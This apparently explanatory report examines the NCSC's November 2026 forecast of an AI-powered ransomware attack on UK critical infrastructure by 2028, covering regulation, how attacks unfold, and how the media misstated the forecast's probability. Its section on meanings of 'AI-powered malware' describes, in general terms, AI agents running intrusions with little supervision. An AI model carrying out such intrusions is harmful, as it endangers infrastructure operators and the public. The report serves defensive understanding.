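# Richard Horne's November 2026 warning of AI-enabled ransomware attacks on UK critical infrastructure

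## The NCSC, ransomware and critical infrastructure

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the United Kingdom's technical authority on cyber security and part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. On 3 November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, launched its Annual Review with a speech on artificial intelligence (AI) and neglected technology. The NCSC also forecast that by 2028 at least one ransomware attack on the country's critical national infrastructure (CNI) would involve AI-powered malware, and rated this "highly likely". Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. CNI means the systems and services, such as energy, water and health, whose loss would seriously harm the country. "AI-powered malware" is the least precise of these terms, and whether the forecast comes true depends a good deal on how that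 term is interpreted.

### What the NCSC does and what it can compel

The government created the NCSC in 2016 out of several older bodies. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, lists these as GCHQ's information-security arm, the national computer emergency response team, a GCHQ unit that wrote threat assessments for departments, and the cyber functions of the centre that then protected national infrastructure. The NCSC publishes guidance for everyone from households to power companies, and helps victims of successful attacks limit the harm and recover. It managed 429 incidents in the year to September 2025, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, a guide to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill now before Parliament.

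The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which gives it access to secret intelligence. Horne (2024), in *NCSC CEO’s speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review*, cited that access when he said that hostile activity in UK cyberspace had grown more frequent, sophisticated and intense. Outsiders therefore cannot check all the evidence behind an NCSC judgement and have to assess it partly from what companies and researchers publish.

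Horne came from the accountancy firm PwC, where he had chaired the UK cyber security practice. According to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), his appointment, which came with a seat on GCHQ's board, was announced in April 2024. He took over from an interim chief executive that October.

Horne's organisation, the NCSC, cannot make a water company replace an old server or fine one that refuses. The NCSC states in its Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of principles against which operators can measure their defences, that it has "no regulatory responsibilities". It does not make policy either, though its staff can lobby in public. The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall* covers a blog post in which two senior NCSC technologists did so.

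The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 require operators of certain essential services to take proportionate security measures and report incidents that significantly disrupt those services. Twelve regulators enforce the rules, each in its own field. In energy, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero leads, the regulator Ofgem monitors compliance, and the NCSC gives technical support, according to techUK's *Government sets out ambitions for security and resilience*.

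Horne has defended this arrangement. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he described the NCSC's role as empowering the regulators and gave the example of a water company that had spent less on cyber security than he would have liked. Such a company will answer that its regulator fixes its prices for years at a time, and that those prices determine what it can invest. A separate cyber regulator could then demand spending that the price regulator had ruled out. He also credited financial regulators with a major improvement in security at the big banks over the previous decade. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on every regulator doing the job well, and the government concedes in its guide to the Bill that implementation has been inconsistent and that some sectors are relatively more vulnerable as a result.

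The Bill would change the flow of information to the NCSC more than the NCSC's powers. Regulated organisations would have to notify their regulator and the NCSC at the same time, with a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Ministers would gain a power to issue directions when an imminent threat endangers national security. The UK government's *Power to direct regulators* includes a hypothetical case in which a hostile state invades a partner country. The NCSC assesses that the threat to the UK has risen, and the Secretary of State has the power to issue a direction.

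The Bill is not yet law. The Commons considered Lords amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to take the Bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after it passes, the reporting duty and the power of direction will need secondary legislation to take effect.

### What counts as critical national infrastructure

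The official definition of critical infrastructure is narrower than the everyday phrase suggests. It covers only the assets, facilities, systems, networks and processes, and the essential workers who run them, whose loss or compromise could do major harm to essential services or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. Essential services include those whose failure could kill many people. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the NCSC's counterpart for physical and personnel security, gives this definition on its *Contact Us* page. A lead government department for each sector decides which assets meet it.

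Officials count thirteen sectors of critical national infrastructure (CNI). Margaret Read, of the Treasury's infrastructure unit, listed them in June 2026 in the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) as chemicals, civil nuclear, communications, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, space, transport, and water and wastewater. She put data centres under communications. The NPSA also says there are thirteen sectors but names fourteen, because it lists data centres separately. The mismatch looks like a clerical error. The UK government classed data centres as CNI only in September 2024, the first such designation in almost a decade.

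Private organisations own and run much of this infrastructure, and CNI status alone does not create a legal duty to secure it. The NIS Regulations cover energy, transport, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. Telecommunications and finance have their own legislation. Food and space are CNI sectors but fall outside the NIS Regulations, and the government mentions them only as examples of sectors that can use its free guidance. Wastewater is also outside the regulations, so they can cover a water company's drinking water treatment works but not its sewage works.

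It can also be hard to tell whether an attack has hit CNI. A ransomware gang might lock the computers of a food wholesaler, or of a small firm that maintains software for hospitals. Both victims belong to a critical sector in the loose sense, but a government department decides whether either is a critical element, and the public may never learn what it decided.

### How a ransomware attack unfolds

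In a ransomware attack, the encryption that the victim notices comes late. The attacker first needs a way in: a password that an employee typed into a fake login page, a flaw in an internet-facing device, or a phone call that persuades a help desk to reset someone's account. The foothold is often an ordinary user's computer with little of value on it.

The intruder then spreads through the network. They look for the accounts of administrators, who can install software and change settings across it, and find where the organisation keeps its important files and backups. This can take hours or weeks. They also copy data to their own machines. Finally, they delete or disable whatever backups they can reach and launch the encrypting program on as many computers as possible at once, often at night or over a weekend.

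Ransomware typically encrypts each file with a new key, then encrypts that key with a public key whose private counterpart only the attackers hold. The files stay on the victim's disks but can't be read without the private key. The attackers leave a note demanding payment for it, usually in cryptocurrency. They now commonly steal data as well and threaten to publish it if the victim does not pay. Good backups let the victim restore encrypted files but don't stop the attackers from publishing stolen data, and some gangs no longer encrypt files at all.

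Defenders have their best chance of stopping a ransomware attack between the break-in and the encryption. Regulators learn little about this period under current UK law, because operators do not have to report an incident until it has significantly disrupted a service. The government's guide to the Bill gives the example of criminals who have broken into a hospital's systems and are waiting to lock staff out. The hospital does not have to report them until they act. The Bill would close this gap by widening the duty to report.

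Few criminals do all of this themselves, because breaking into networks, writing reliable encryption software, negotiating with victims and laundering the proceeds require different skills. Some specialise in breaking in and sell the access to others. Developers rent their ransomware to customers, called affiliates, for a share of the takings, an arrangement known as ransomware as a service.

James Babbage, a director general at the National Crime Agency (NCA), told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee how this market developed among Russian-speaking criminals. Early gangs such as Conti were closed groups. LockBit then offered its ransomware to any affiliate, and listed 2,350 victims on its website over four or five years. The NCA and foreign police forces broke up much of that operation in February 2024, taking down 11,000 web domains and 40 servers. The market splintered, and Babbage believed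 the cyber crime threat had stayed level between 2023 and 2024, though he expected the plateau to be short. The newer DragonForce supplies tools that individual criminals build into their own ransomware, which makes it even easier to enter the market.

A market like this also spreads new techniques quickly. If one developer works out how to use AI well at any stage of an attack, affiliates can rent the result without understanding how it works. Forecasts about AI and ransomware therefore depend more on the skill of a few suppliers than on the skill of the average criminal.

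### An old server left in service

Suppose a water company installed a server in 2012 so that staff could log in from home. The server's login program has a bug that lets the extra characters of an overlong username spill into a part of memory where the machine treats them as commands. This bug is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use. It does no harm until somebody writes an exploit, in this case a short script that takes control of the server by sending the right overlong username.

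When the maker learns of the mistake, it issues a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. The patch protects only customers who install it. Attackers can compare the program before and after the update to work out where the flaw was, then build an exploit to use against customers who have not yet updated.

In 2023 the maker ends all support for that version. Researchers keep finding flaws in it, but the maker no longer fixes them. The company keeps the server because its program for scheduling repair crews won't run on anything newer, and it would rather spend money on pipes than on replacing both. This is an example of technical debt, the accumulated risk and cost of keeping old, unsupported or unpatched technology in use. The debt grows even if nobody touches the server, because the flaws pile up and more of the company's work comes to depend on it.

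Horne told the same committee that organisations find it hard to justify replacing such legacy systems, because doing so may not advance their main purpose and newer technology competes for the same money. He added that many attacks still exploit badly configured systems and careless administration of powerful accounts, weaknesses that existed 20 years ago. Patching would not fix these weaknesses. At least in July 2025, he thought the work required of defenders was not changing very fast, even as the threat rose.

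### Office IT and operational technology

Infrastructure companies use information technology (IT) for email, payroll, customer accounts and similar work, and operational technology (OT) to control physical processes, such as switching electricity or opening a sluice gate. In a waterworks, the OT includes sensors that measure pressure and chlorine, small industrial computers that start and stop pumps, and the screens that operators monitor in the control room.

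OT tends to be older than IT and harder to patch. A pump controller may stay in place for decades, and updating it can mean halting the process it runs. Many such devices were designed when nobody expected them to share a network with anything else, and they carry out any correctly formed command without checking who sent it. Companies have since connected them to office networks for remote maintenance and data collection. The UK government's *Energy sector cyber security strategy* calls joining legacy infrastructure to new technology "a complex challenge".

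Most ransomware targets ordinary office computers, but an attack on them can often stop a physical service too, even if the attacker knows nothing about industrial control. An operator who finds ransomware on the office network may not know how far the intruder has gone, and may shut down pumps or turbines as a precaution. The service may also depend on the office systems. A hospital with working theatres and a full staff still has to cancel operations if blood-test results do not arrive. In June 2024, a cyber attack on a pathology supplier led to the postponement of more than 11,000 NHS appointments and procedures and, according to the government, contributed to a patient's death.

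### Three meanings of AI-powered malware

Writers on the subject use "AI-powered malware" for at least three things, and they do not always say which they have in mind.

In the most modest form, a criminal uses a language model, a system that generates text and computer code, to draft or repair parts of a ransomware program. The finished program contains no AI and behaves on the victim's network like any other ransomware. Investigators who recover a copy can seldom prove how its author wrote it, unless the code contains telltale comments or they obtain the author's chat records. The AI's help lets the criminal work faster and with less skill.

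Other malware calls on a model while it runs. The program carries written instructions in place of some of its code, sends them to a model over the internet, and executes the commands that come back. Those commands can differ from one machine to the next, which makes security tools that search for known code less effective. But the attacker depends on the program being able to reach the model, defenders may notice the traffic, and the company that hosts the model can close the account. Packing a small model into the malware avoids those problems but makes the program larger and less capable.

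The phrase is also used loosely for an AI agent that carries out the intrusion, doing work that a human intruder would otherwise do. The model operates hacking tools in a loop. It scans a network, processes the output, selects an exploit, tries it and adjusts when it fails, with a person supervising closely or hardly at all. Strictly speaking, the agent is not malware, and the ransomware it installs at the end may be ordinary.

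Under the modest reading, the forecast for 2028 would be met if one gang's programmer used a coding assistant, though this would be hard to prove. An AI agent that carried out a whole attack on an infrastructure company's network, from first foothold to encryption, would be a much larger event. Defenders now have hours or weeks to catch an intruder, and such an agent might leave them very little time.

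## What the NCSC said on 3 November 2026 and what it forecasts

*Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (Horne, 2026) begins with a woman running for a London Underground train. In one version of her life she catches it, gets home early, discovers that her partner is having an affair and ends the relationship. In the other the doors close and she takes a later train. Horne then discusses how much easier AI has made it to attack old technology.

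"For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," he told the audience. He meant technical debt, such as the water company's old server, and organisations that put off upgrades in the name of "cost efficiency". Real victims have had such debt too. Ransomware crippled Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Western Isles, in November 2023. According to *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026), auditors later reported that many of the weaknesses the attackers used had come to light in 2021–22 and had not been fixed.

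According to Horne, AI lets attackers find and exploit flaws that organisations have tolerated for far too long, "at a scale that was once unimaginable", but has not created new ways to attack. His evidence, reported by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, was that major technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. These repair counts are good evidence that people are finding flaws faster, but much weaker evidence that criminals are using more of them. Martin adds that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation.

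Horne warned of "a real prospect" that, in the coming months, cyber incidents in the UK would increase on an unprecedented scale.

He then addressed the people who set budgets, warning that executives who fail to act will have to explain themselves to their investors, staff and customers "when food isn't on shelves, lights aren't on, businesses have gone under". He listed physical processes that now depend on computers, from electricity switching to refrigeration, and mentioned a recent attack on the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets. He asked leaders to stop connecting systems to the internet without a good reason, and to treat Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate for basic security controls, as a starting point. He was also hopeful about AI in defence, calling it potentially one of the field's greatest opportunities, though most headlines left this out.

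Several of the best-known reports of the speech appeared before Horne gave it. Martin's report uses "will say" throughout, and the Associated Press (AP) published its story shortly after midnight in London. The journalists were therefore working from text the NCSC had sent out in advance. O'Sullivan, writing that afternoon, reported that Horne had said the same phrases, so the quotations look reliable.

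### Where the "highly likely" judgement appears

The NCSC issued four texts around the launch: the speech, the Annual Review, titled *The State of the Cyber Nation*, a press release, and a separate intelligence assessment. News stories often did not distinguish between them.

The full headline of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The headline credits the warning to Horne personally, leaves out the probability and does not mention ransomware.

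The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* examines how attackers use AI now and projects the threat to 2028. It comes from NCSC Assessment, a team of analysts who combine classified intelligence with information from industry, academic work and open sources.

One chapter of the Review, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), deals directly with AI. In its summary, the NCSC says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they operate.

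The ransomware forecast comes from the Review (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*, a post on the technology blog The IT Nerd (2026), links it to the AI chapter. None of the journalists quotes Horne as saying "highly likely" in his speech. Martin, who had the advance text and quoted it at length, credits the forecast to "the NCSC" and most of the rest to Horne.

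The Review probably repeats a judgement first made in the assessment. O'Sullivan attributes a companion forecast, about China and Russia, to the assessment, while Constantin quotes that forecast in a story about the Review. If both documents contain the forecast, they may well both contain the judgement.

The origin matters because analysts use "highly likely" in an assessment to mean a defined numerical range, whereas "a real prospect" in a speech has no fixed meaning.

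### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

| Forecast | Deadline | Wording | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK CNI | "by 2028" | "highly likely" | Annual Review |
| China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations | "by 2028" | "highly likely" | Assessment, according to O'Sullivan |
| Cyber incidents rise to a number without precedent | "in the coming months" | "a real prospect" | Horne's speech |

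Any of these forecasts could come true without the others. One gang attacking one victim would fulfil the ransomware forecast, even in a year when total incidents fell. Total incidents could also reach a record high because criminals attacked shops and small manufacturers, without using AI in their malware or hitting any CNI operator.

The forecast about states is the hardest to check. Constantin quotes the NCSC as expecting China, Russia and others to "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals". Much of that activity is espionage, which the victim may never notice, and "routinely" has no defined threshold. An NCSC analyst with access to secret intelligence might be able to tell whether the forecast was right, but hardly anybody else could.

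The predicted rise in incidents is the easiest forecast to check and the first that can be checked. The NCSC counts incidents in years ending in August, so the next Review, which should appear in autumn 2027, will show whether they rose if the NCSC keeps its categories the same. However, Horne did not specify which count he meant. The NCSC publishes the number of reports it receives, incidents it helps with and incidents it rates as nationally significant, and these can move in different directions.

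### How the wording changed in the news

Most people outside the UK saw AP's story, which ran on American news sites. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) states in its headline that the UK "will face" such attacks and in its first sentence that it "will likely face" them. It mentions ransomware, the event the NCSC forecast, only as something the attacks "could include". None of these phrases matches the NCSC's "highly likely".

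*The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) changed the event being forecast as well as the odds. It reported that UK infrastructure is likely to fall victim to repeated AI-powered attacks within two years, probably from Russia, China and other hostile states. This conflates the NCSC's ransomware forecast with its forecast about states. The ransomware forecast covered an attack by attackers of any kind, and criminals carry out most ransomware attacks. The article also made a substantial addition by describing the attacks as "repeated".

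Other coverage understated the forecast. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* says the UK "could be hit" by 2028 and uses "highly likely" only for the growth in the efficiency and scale of hostile activity. The NCSC did use the phrase for that judgement, but readers would not learn that it also made a firm forecast about a particular kind of attack.

Even the careful reports have lapses. Constantin's article gives the ransomware forecast correctly, but its page title describes AI malware as "likely to hit UK infrastructure". Martin also gives the forecast correctly, but both Martin and AP write that China and Russia "will" routinely use AI, whereas the NCSC called this highly likely.

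The NCSC bears some of the blame, because it was the first to describe a probable attack as "attacks" that the country was "facing", in the headline of its press release. An editor in a hurry would reasonably assume that the headline matched the NCSC's judgement.

### What "highly likely" means in numbers

UK intelligence analysts attach fixed probability ranges to their words so that a minister who reads "likely" knows how probable the writer thinks an event is. The ranges come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), an office that sets standards for analysts across government, and the NCSC's assessment team uses them. The standard published version of the yardstick is as follows.

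| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40–50% |
| Likely, or probable | about 55–75% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% or more |

On this scale, AP's "likely" more than doubles the chance that the attack will not happen, from 10–20% to 25–45%. "Will" reduces that chance to zero. Horne's "real prospect" is not on the scale. It sounds like "realistic possibility", which means a little under even odds, but nothing suggests that Horne was using it as a technical term.

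Constantin reports that the NCSC thought it "almost certain" that AI would act as a force multiplier for attackers, a stronger phrase than it used for the ransomware attack. The analysts were evidently less sure about that attack, which they gave a probability of 80–90%. Between one and two in ten forecasts of this strength should fail, so if 2028 passes without such an attack, that will not by itself show that the estimate was wrong.

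A monthly figure may make a two-year probability easier to picture. If the chance of such an attack is the same every month, *p*, then the chance of getting through *n* months without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 80% or 90% and solving for *p* gives the monthly chance that the forecast implies.

The monthly chance depends on the deadline, and "by 2028" is ambiguous. If it means the end of 2028, the period runs about 26 months from the speech and the monthly chance is 6–8.5%. If it means the start of 2028, the period is 14 months and the chance is 11–15%. The press release's phrase, "within two years", gives 24 months and a monthly chance of roughly 6.5–9%.

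The later dates are more plausible. The NCSC's previous assessment, published in May 2025, used "by 2027" and "over the next two years" for what was plainly the same period, which ended well into 2027. The November press release pairs "by 2028" with "within two years" in the same way. Reading the forecast as a claim about the next 14 months probably gives it more urgency than the analysts intended.

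This is an illustration. The NCSC has not published a monthly figure, and nothing indicates that its analysts worked this way. The monthly chance is more likely to start low and climb than to stay constant, because AI models are improving quickly and criminals take time to adopt new tools.

The simple model still shows how much an uneventful year should count against the forecast. Using the end-of-2028 deadline, if no attack has happened by November 2027, the chance of one in the remaining 14 months is between 58% and 71%, down from the original 80–90% and only "likely" on the yardstick. If the monthly chance is rising, an uneventful first year should lower the forecast by less than that.

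The model also gives a probability for "repeated" attacks, to use Woollacott's word. If attacks arrive independently at a steady average rate, an 80–90% chance of at least one implies an average of 1.6 to 2.3 attacks over the whole period, and a 48–67% chance of two or more. So even someone who fully accepts the NCSC's forecast should think repeated attacks only about as likely as not, or somewhat more likely.

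An average of about two attacks in 26 months is not many. In a lecture in June 2026, Horne said that more than 200 incidents had affected CNI and its "supporting ecosystem" in a year, around three-quarters of them linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a summary by the defence think tank that hosted the lecture. That leaves about 50 a year with no link to a state, or a little over 100 in 26 months. If one in every 50 to 70 of those were a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware, the forecast would be about right. Not all of them will have been ransomware, so the share among ransomware attacks would have to be higher. Even so, 80–90% looks cautious if "AI-powered" covers any program that a criminal wrote with a coding assistant, though the forecast is much bolder if the malware has to use a model as it runs.

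### How the forecast developed from 2024

The NCSC had published two earlier assessments of AI and cyber attacks, each looking about two years ahead, and the forecasts grew more specific over time.

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, and in its press release it singled out ransomware as a threat that would grow. Nobody can really check this forecast, because although the number of attacks may well rise, measuring AI's contribution would require knowing how many there would have been without it.

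The NCSC thought AI would help attackers most with social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access. Models could already write convincing phishing messages without the spelling mistakes that used to give them away, and the NCSC rated it highly likely that this would increase. It also expected AI to help attackers identify the valuable files in stolen data. The NCSC said ransomware gangs were already using AI for reconnaissance, phishing and coding, and would almost certainly continue.

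By May 2025 the NCSC was paying more attention to software flaws. It expected AI tools to make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027, and warned of a growing divide between organisations that could keep up and those that could not. It thought it highly likely that the spread of these tools would give a wider range of states and criminals access to AI-enabled intrusion. It also said the growing use of AI inside CNI "almost certainly" gave adversaries a larger surface to attack, and Woollacott found very similar wording in the 2026 Review. It considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The NCSC saw AI creating new weaknesses in CNI, but did not yet forecast a ransomware attack on it.

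In his June 2026 lecture, Horne forecast that by 2028 attackers "will likely" use AI-enabled capabilities to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's summary. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* dropped the "likely" in the line under its headline, which states that hackers "will" do so. Also in June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued an alert about AI and cyber security that put the timeline at months, not years. Horne's reference to "the coming months" in November is consistent with that timeline.

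The NCSC may have grown more worried between June and November, but its change from "likely" to "highly likely" is poor evidence of that, because the two forecasts are about different events. The June forecast was of exploitation "at scale across" CNI, which means many break-ins in many places, while the November forecast would be correct if there were one ransomware attack. An analyst whose opinion had not changed could give the first a probability of 65% and the second 85%.

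The NCSC's forecast changed more in subject than in strength. In 2024 the NCSC predicted a trend in cyber attacks in general. By November 2026 it was predicting a specific type of attack on a specific type of target by a stated year, and it gave a probability. This forecast is harder to make and more useful, though it still has gaps.

The NCSC's position on autonomy has changed less than the news coverage might suggest. O'Sullivan reports that the NCSC still expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and expand what they already do, rather than to hand whole attacks over to autonomous systems.

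### What the NCSC left undefined

The analysts do not expect attackers to hand over whole attacks to AI, so by "AI-powered malware" they probably did not mean that an AI agent must run the attack from initial access to encryption. The term could still mean either ransomware that criminals write with a model's help or ransomware that uses a model as it runs. The second reading fits the words better, because "AI-powered" usually describes how software works rather than how it was written.

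It is also unclear whether a failed attempt counts. The forecast is that attackers will use the malware "in" an attack "on" infrastructure, and a security team that removes an intruder before encryption starts would still say it had been attacked. Counting failed attempts makes the forecast easier to satisfy but also harder to check, because organisations seldom disclose attacks they stopped.

Suppliers are a further difficulty, because few of them will officially be CNI. But Horne's count of incidents in June included the "supporting ecosystem" as well as CNI, so the NCSC tends to look at the two together. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres, managed IT providers and critical suppliers under the UK's cyber rules. A supplier that isn't CNI could then have the same duty to report as the hospital it serves.

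Then somebody has to make the facts public, and the Bill's notices to regulators and the NCSC might not do that. A company that pays the ransom quickly may never appear on the criminals' websites either. Even when an attack is known to be ransomware, an investigator still has to find out what AI did and get permission to disclose it from a client that may have legal and financial reasons to refuse.

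The NCSC made the forecast and is also the body best placed to judge whether it comes true. By 2028 it may know that it was right but be unable to say why. This problem is common with intelligence judgements and doesn't suggest bad faith, but outsiders who want to check the forecast need a test that relies on public evidence.

### A test that an outsider could apply

The following rules would settle most cases. They involve some arbitrary choices, which is unavoidable given how much the NCSC left open.

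1. **Dates.** The attack begins between 3 November 2026 and 31 December 2028. Evidence about it can emerge until the end of 2029, since investigations are slow.
2. **Victim.** The victim provides a service in the UK in one of the thirteen CNI sectors, or it supplies such an organisation and its failure interrupts the service. In the government sector only central departments and their agencies count. This is wider than the official definition, but an outsider can apply it.
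3. **Attack.** The intruders encrypt systems or steal data, and they demand payment. If defenders stop them before they do either, the case goes down as a near miss and does not count.
4. **AI.** The victim, the NCSC, the National Crime Agency, a regulator, a court or a security company that investigated states publicly what AI did. A security company has products to sell, so its word counts only if it publishes technical evidence, such as the instructions that the malware sent to a model, or if one of the others agrees.

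The forecast is met if the malware called on an AI model while it ran, or if an AI agent carried out most of the intrusion. If AI only helped to write the program, the forecast is met on the loose reading. That case should be recorded separately, because otherwise a single chat log showing that a programmer used AI would count the same as a new kind of attack.

If no case has qualified by the end of 2029, the forecast should be recorded as "not confirmed". Anyone scoring many forecasts will have to count that as a miss, but it would be weak evidence that the forecast was wrong, because a victim might have kept an attack quiet. An NCSC statement that no such attack took place would be much stronger evidence.

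Earlier attacks show how the rules work, if one ignores the dates. In 2024 the INC Ransom gang stole data from NHS Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish health board, threatened to release three terabytes of it and later published the stolen files. Hospitals could still treat patients, but the attack meets the second and third rules because the board provides health care and the gang used the data for extortion. The attack on a pathology supplier that disrupted NHS care that June also meets them, because the supplier's failure interrupted the service. The attack on the Western Isles council does not, because the council is a local authority, although islanders who went without its services might reasonably object to that exclusion.

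None of these cases would pass the fourth rule, based on what O'Sullivan and the government have reported. A case can pass only if an investigator looked for signs of AI, found them and published them, and few investigators had much reason to look in 2023 and 2024.

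## Three views of the warning

Investigators have published few cases, so people judge the NCSC's forecast largely by what they already think about AI and criminals. The NCSC argues that AI speeds up familiar attacks and that neglected technology lets them succeed. Some people find this too mild because they think that the attacks have already begun or that AI will soon run them without human help. Sceptics think the familiar methods matter far more than the AI. These views overlap, and in June Horne signed a statement that critics can quote against his more measured November forecast.

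### The NCSC's argument

The NCSC's reasoning has five main premises, and it attached a probability to three of them.

1. Attackers will go on wanting the same things. The NCSC thinks AI is "unlikely" to change their goals fundamentally.
2. Organisations have left themselves open to attack. AI "did not create these cybersecurity weaknesses", the NCSC wrote in a passage that Martin quotes. It blamed years of technical debt and missing basic protections, and presented this as fact, with no probability.
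3. AI will multiply what skilled attackers can do. The NCSC called this "almost certain", according to Constantin.
4. AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors in general. The NCSC called this "highly likely".
5. Attackers will use AI more to extend existing techniques than to find brand new vulnerabilities. ABC News reports this comparison without a term from the yardstick.

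The NCSC bases its ransomware forecast and a similar forecast about states on these premises. It also considers China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and highly likely to have the intent.

The NCSC is more confident that AI helps skilled attackers than that it helps attackers in general. This makes sense because a skilled intruder can tell when a model has suggested a command that would crash the target or alert its defenders, while a beginner may run the command and lose access. The NCSC drew a similar distinction in May 2025, when it judged AI highly likely to help skilled attackers discover zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maker. It also wrote that AI would almost certainly improve "elements of" intrusion operations, which fits its belief that people will continue to direct them.

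The word "unlikely" is harder to interpret. On the official yardstick, it would mean that the NCSC sees about a 25–35% chance of AI fundamentally changing what attackers want. The chapter's summary probably uses the word in its everyday sense, which is a reason for some caution about turning the Review's other terms into percentages. That caution applies less to the ransomware forecast if the forecast came from the separate assessment.

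The Review's figures on how attacks start support its emphasis on old weaknesses. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents in large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or exploitation of a remote service. State-linked hackers also often got in through internet-facing applications, using flaws for which the maker had already issued a patch. If well-funded intelligence services can rely on such flaws, ransomware gangs have little need for more advanced methods.

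The NCSC's claim that AI will mostly extend existing techniques is consistent with AI finding new flaws, because searching for unknown flaws is itself an existing technique that AI can speed up. ABC News reported that in the week before Horne's speech, governments and companies rushed out updates after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. Although the flaws were new, exploiting either one would allow a familiar kind of attack, in which the attacker takes control of a web server remotely without a password.

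Some people outside government read the warning similarly. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, which sells automated security testing, was one of four industry figures whose replies The IT Nerd published the day after the speech. In Fredde's reading, AI makes familiar methods faster and perhaps available to more people, but the NCSC was not claiming that ransomware had developed "a mind of its own". Fredde warned against confusing AI-assisted attacks with fully autonomous ones.

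The last step in the NCSC's argument is the weakest. Its premises support a forecast of more and faster attacks, but they don't show that criminals will use AI in the malware itself. A gang that gets in with a stolen password and encrypts files with a rented program has little reason to add a language model to that program. The conclusion holds if "AI-powered" is read loosely enough to include malware written with a coding assistant, because programmers of every kind now use these tools.

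The NCSC can also consistently give its conclusion the same probability as one of its premises, because a single gang could carry out the attack even if AI did little for attackers as a whole. If the attack could happen only when AI made attackers faster in general, its probability could not exceed that of the premise and would usually be lower. If, for illustration, there is an 85% chance that AI makes attackers faster in general, and the chance of an attack is 90% if it does and 50% if it does not, the overall chance is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or 84%, which is still "highly likely".

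### Why the warning may be too mild

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries issued a joint appeal to business leaders. Horne signed for the UK, and two officials signed for the United States, one of them from the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the six wrote that they expected frontier AI models, the most capable ones, to exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They put the timeline at months, not years.

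That last sentence refers to what AI will be able to do, though it could easily be read as a forecast of attacks within months. The agency heads did not predict an attack on infrastructure by any date, and they used no terms from a probability scale. They also gave no evidence for their belief that industry was underestimating AI. Someone could therefore accept the whole statement and still think 2028 a reasonable date for the NCSC's forecast, because criminals take time to adopt what a new model makes possible.

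The agency heads also wrote in the statement that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", which is more awkward for the NCSC. Its forecast covers about two years and assumes, much as its May 2025 assessment did, that people will still direct most attacks throughout that period. If such assumptions go out of date within months, the NCSC should revise its forecasts much more often than once every year or two, and readers should trust the later part of each forecast less.

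The June statement was also gloomier than the November forecast about the balance between attack and defence. The signatories expected AI to improve defence "over time", but wrote about faster and more sophisticated attacks in the present tense. They also expected new zero-days to emerge as AI systems develop, whereas in November Horne and the NCSC focused on flaws that organisations had tolerated for years. The signatories asked leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with unsupported technology, restrict access and rehearse for incidents, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

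Governments were already worried about particular models. The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The six agency heads published their statement while the controls were in force, but they named no model in it.

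Mishcon de Reya's summary of the statement is closer to the NCSC's November position than to the prediction of imminent disaster that a reader might take from the word "months". The firm told clients that AI was likely to intensify existing threats rather than replace them with entirely new methods. It also expected the most advanced AI operations to remain mostly with highly capable states, while other groups used commercial or open-source tools. The agency heads had not made that point about states.

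The NCSC's language has since become more urgent, at least in the title of its December 2026 blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

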